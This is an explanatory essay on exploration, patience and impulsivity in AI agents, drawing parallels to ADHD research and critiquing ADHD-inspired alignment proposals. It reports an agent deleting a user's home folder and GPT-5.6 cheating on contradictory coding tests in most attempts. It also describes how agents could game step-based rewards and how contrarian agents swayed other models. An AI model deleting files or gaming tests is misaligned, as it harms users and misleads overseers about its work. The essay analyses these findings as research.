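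This kind of curiosity could prevent accidents. When GPT-5.6 wiped a user's home folder by mistake, checking which folder the command would affect might have saved the files. Such a check is directed exploration that only reads information. A reward for discovery doesn't necessarily distinguish between reading a file and deleting it to see what happens, so designers have to add that distinction. *Learning to Explore* (2026) presents a method for teaching agents when and how to explore, and warns that more capable exploration could lead to unintended behavior if developers don't constrain it enough.

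### How patient language models are

On the standard questionnaire about sooner and later payments, language models look more patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports discount rates κ below 0.005 for models, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a delayed payment loses half its value after more than 200 days for models and about 77 days for people. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic curve, as people's choices do, and that the curve fitted larger models better.

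Other tests suggest that this patience is not a stable trait. A bigger payment should make waiting more attractive and a longer delay should make it less attractive, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices did not follow this pattern. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), some models, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more steeply when told to focus on the future.

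Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered Qwen3-4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. In some prompts they set a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive before the deadline. The model still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. The best commercial models chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time.

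In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), seven newer models answered the questionnaire under different conditions. Telling a model that it was under pressure raised κ 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation but 12.6-fold when the same sentence followed an earlier set of answers. A payment that normally lost half its value after 200 days would lose half after 71 days in the first case and 16 in the second. The models seemed to treat the follow-up as a cue to change their answers.

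Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) report in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* that AI agents typically react much more strongly than people do to how a choice is presented. A parameter measured with one prompt may therefore not apply to another.

Criminologists have linked low self-control in people to crime, so Ozer and Nti also tested whether models would cheat. When the models answered as themselves, they chose a shortcut in only 1 of 700 written dilemmas. Five of the models then worked on coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no correct program could pass every test. Two Claude models never cheated, but GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, though it had never chosen a shortcut in the dilemmas. Pressure had no clear effect on cheating after correction for multiple comparisons.

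Conflicting instructions explain the cheating better than a lack of self-control does, so these results don't show that GPT-5.6 is impulsive. The agents were told to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When the researchers added that the specification took priority, all seven models stopped cheating.

The questionnaire also records only a model's answers about dollars and days, not the discount factor γ used in its training. A model trained with γ = 0 could still choose the larger, later payment on the questionnaire.

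### What the human findings predict for agents

In the largest study of exploration and impulsivity, impulsive people chose more randomly but did not seek more novelty. This suggests that raising an agent's temperature should not make it seek out uncertain options more. In Little Alchemy, models did choose little-used elements more often at higher temperatures, which seems to contradict this. But a random choice is more likely than a habitual one to land on a little-used element, so the increase may reflect randomness rather than interest in the unknown.

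The effect of a higher temperature on AI models depends on the task, although the lower winnings of people with ADHD suggest that it should reduce an agent's reward. It slightly helped models that were repeating themselves in Little Alchemy, but it lowered the final accuracy of the coding models rewarded for certainty. Both results make sense because randomness helps an agent that is stuck and hurts one that already chooses well.

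People with more ADHD symptoms did better in one foraging task, apparently because the others stayed too long at each patch. Some artificial agents also tend to stay too long, including the one in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025). *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) explains that the best strategy is hard to learn because the agent has to compare the current patch with its surroundings over a much longer period. A small bonus for leaving might therefore help such agents, but neither paper reports testing one.

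Steep discounting should make the problem worse, because an impatient agent stays too long in one place. In the earlier example with berry bushes a two-second walk apart, a patient agent leaves each bush after three seconds and collects 4.8 berries a second. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 per second maximizes its discounted reward by staying for four seconds, which lowers its rate to 4.7. A restless agent would make the opposite mistake and leave too early.

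The Horizon Task results suggest that impatience should reduce directed exploration but not affect random exploration. Researchers could test this in a language model by changing its patience directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity that multiplied the odds of long-term choices by up to 3.4, although stronger changes damaged its writing. They did not test whether the more patient model also sought more information.

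Drug studies suggest that random and directed exploration can change separately, as they can in a simple agent. In language models, reasoning usually changes both at once, so it controls each less precisely.

Finally, some traits tend to occur together in people, such as variable choices and steep discounting of delayed rewards. Changing an agent's temperature won't make it impatient, but training it to imitate impulsive people might, because it has learned from human writing in which these traits appear together. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives some support for this, reporting that training models on choices associated with depression also changed how they completed sentences and answered a depression questionnaire. The equivalent experiment for ADHD would show whether a designer can copy one trait without the others.

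### Forum proposals modeled on ADHD

Some people have proposed AI safety methods based on their own experience of ADHD. The most detailed, a forum proposal called PPRGS (short for "perpetual pursuit of reflective goal seeking"), tells a model to keep questioning its goals. It gives the model this score to maximize:

score = (efficiency × exploration) + equilibrium ± survival

Efficiency is the success rate on the current path, exploration is the value gained from new directions, equilibrium covers stability and diversity, and survival covers managing resources. Because efficiency and exploration are multiplied together, a model can't score well on them through efficiency alone. If the model has had no recent failures, it must also try an idea that is unlikely to work.

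The proposal copies a way of coping with ADHD rather than the random choices seen in experiments. The basic idea is reasonable because a model that checks its assumptions may avoid settling on a strategy too early. But the score is a proxy. Its first term gives 0.09 to an agent with 0.9 for efficiency and 0.1 for exploration, and 0.25 to an agent with 0.5 for each, even if the first agent was doing exactly what its users wanted. A rule that requires failures is also dangerous wherever a failure can't be undone.

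The proposal's supporters tested six models on ten weekly scenarios, with and without the PPRGS instructions, for 120 sessions in all. They report that the instructions made behavior 2.6 to 31 times more stable, measured by how much each model's weekly score varied on a 30-point scale. But the scale gave up to 10 points for using the PPRGS framework, 10 for following its priorities and 10 for outcomes such as exploring despite a loss of efficiency. A model that had never seen the instructions could hardly score well every week, so the results mainly show that models can follow the instructions consistently.

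The largest reported improvement, a 31-fold drop in standard deviation, is also calculated from an impossible value. The proposal lists Claude Sonnet 4.5's standard deviation as 16.2 without the instructions and 0.52 with them, but ten scores between 0 and 30 can't have a standard deviation above about 15.8. If the figures are variances, the standard deviation fell about 5.6-fold. The experiment did not measure reward hacking or over-optimization. The supporters acknowledge that the models may only be mimicking the framework, and they have invited others to repeat the test.

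Another forum proposal draws on raising neurodivergent children, who began to game a system of points and punishments. It recommends rewarding honest admissions of mistakes and rewarding the steps of a task more than the result, for example 45 points for the steps and 30 for finishing. This resembles MONA's approval of each step and has the same weakness if the judge is easy to fool. An agent could collect the 45 points for steps that look useful and never finish the task. The proposal is based on a family's experience and includes no experiments on AI.

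### Artificial neurodivergence

"Artificial neurodivergence" sounds similar but means variety among agents, not exploration by a single agent. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberately giving agents different goals. One agent might follow rules, another maximize good outcomes and a third seek novelty. The paper distinguishes these differences from random variation.

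The researchers begin their case for variety with a mathematical argument that no one can guarantee the alignment of a sufficiently general AI. It relies on Alan Turing's proof that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop, which is known as the halting problem. This rules out a universal safety test, but engineers can still prove useful facts about a particular, restricted system. The researchers propose a mixture of competing agents, so that no single one can dominate.

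An earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), argues that if the agents' goals are independent, the chance that all of them become harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of five agents has a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all five do is 0.001%. But the chance that at least one does is 41%, so safety depends on whether the others can stop it. Models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions, which makes full independence unlikely.

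In the experiment, language models debated ten ethical topics and produced 1,029 comments. A human expert tried to provoke the commercial models, and two contrarian AI models tried to provoke the open ones. The commercial models rarely changed their positions, while the open models often did and expressed a wider range of ideas. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this variety as a source of resilience.

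The evidence for resilience is weak. The two groups faced different provocateurs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the models. The contrarians also persuaded other open models to accept or tolerate subversive arguments, which means a harmful agent could exploit the same openness. And the debates did not test whether a group of agents could stop one of its members from doing damage.

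The measure of opinion change is also questionable, because a comment that keeps its meaning could still count as a change of opinion. The measure gives a weight of 40% to stability of meaning and 30% each to stability of tone and of the text's complexity. If a comment's meaning stays the same but its complexity changes as much as possible and its tone shifts by a full point on a scale from −1 to 1, it scores 0.4, which is below the default threshold of 0.5. In *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help* (Dolan, 2026), Hector Zenil, one of the researchers, called the results a proof of principle from a simplified setting.

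The closest human finding comes from simulations in which groups foraged best when 5% of their members behaved as though they had ADHD. The corresponding test for AI would give twenty agents the same goal, make one more exploratory, and measure whether its discoveries helped the group more than its mistakes hurt it. The debates can't serve as this test because their agents differed in their models and assigned roles as well as in how much they explored.
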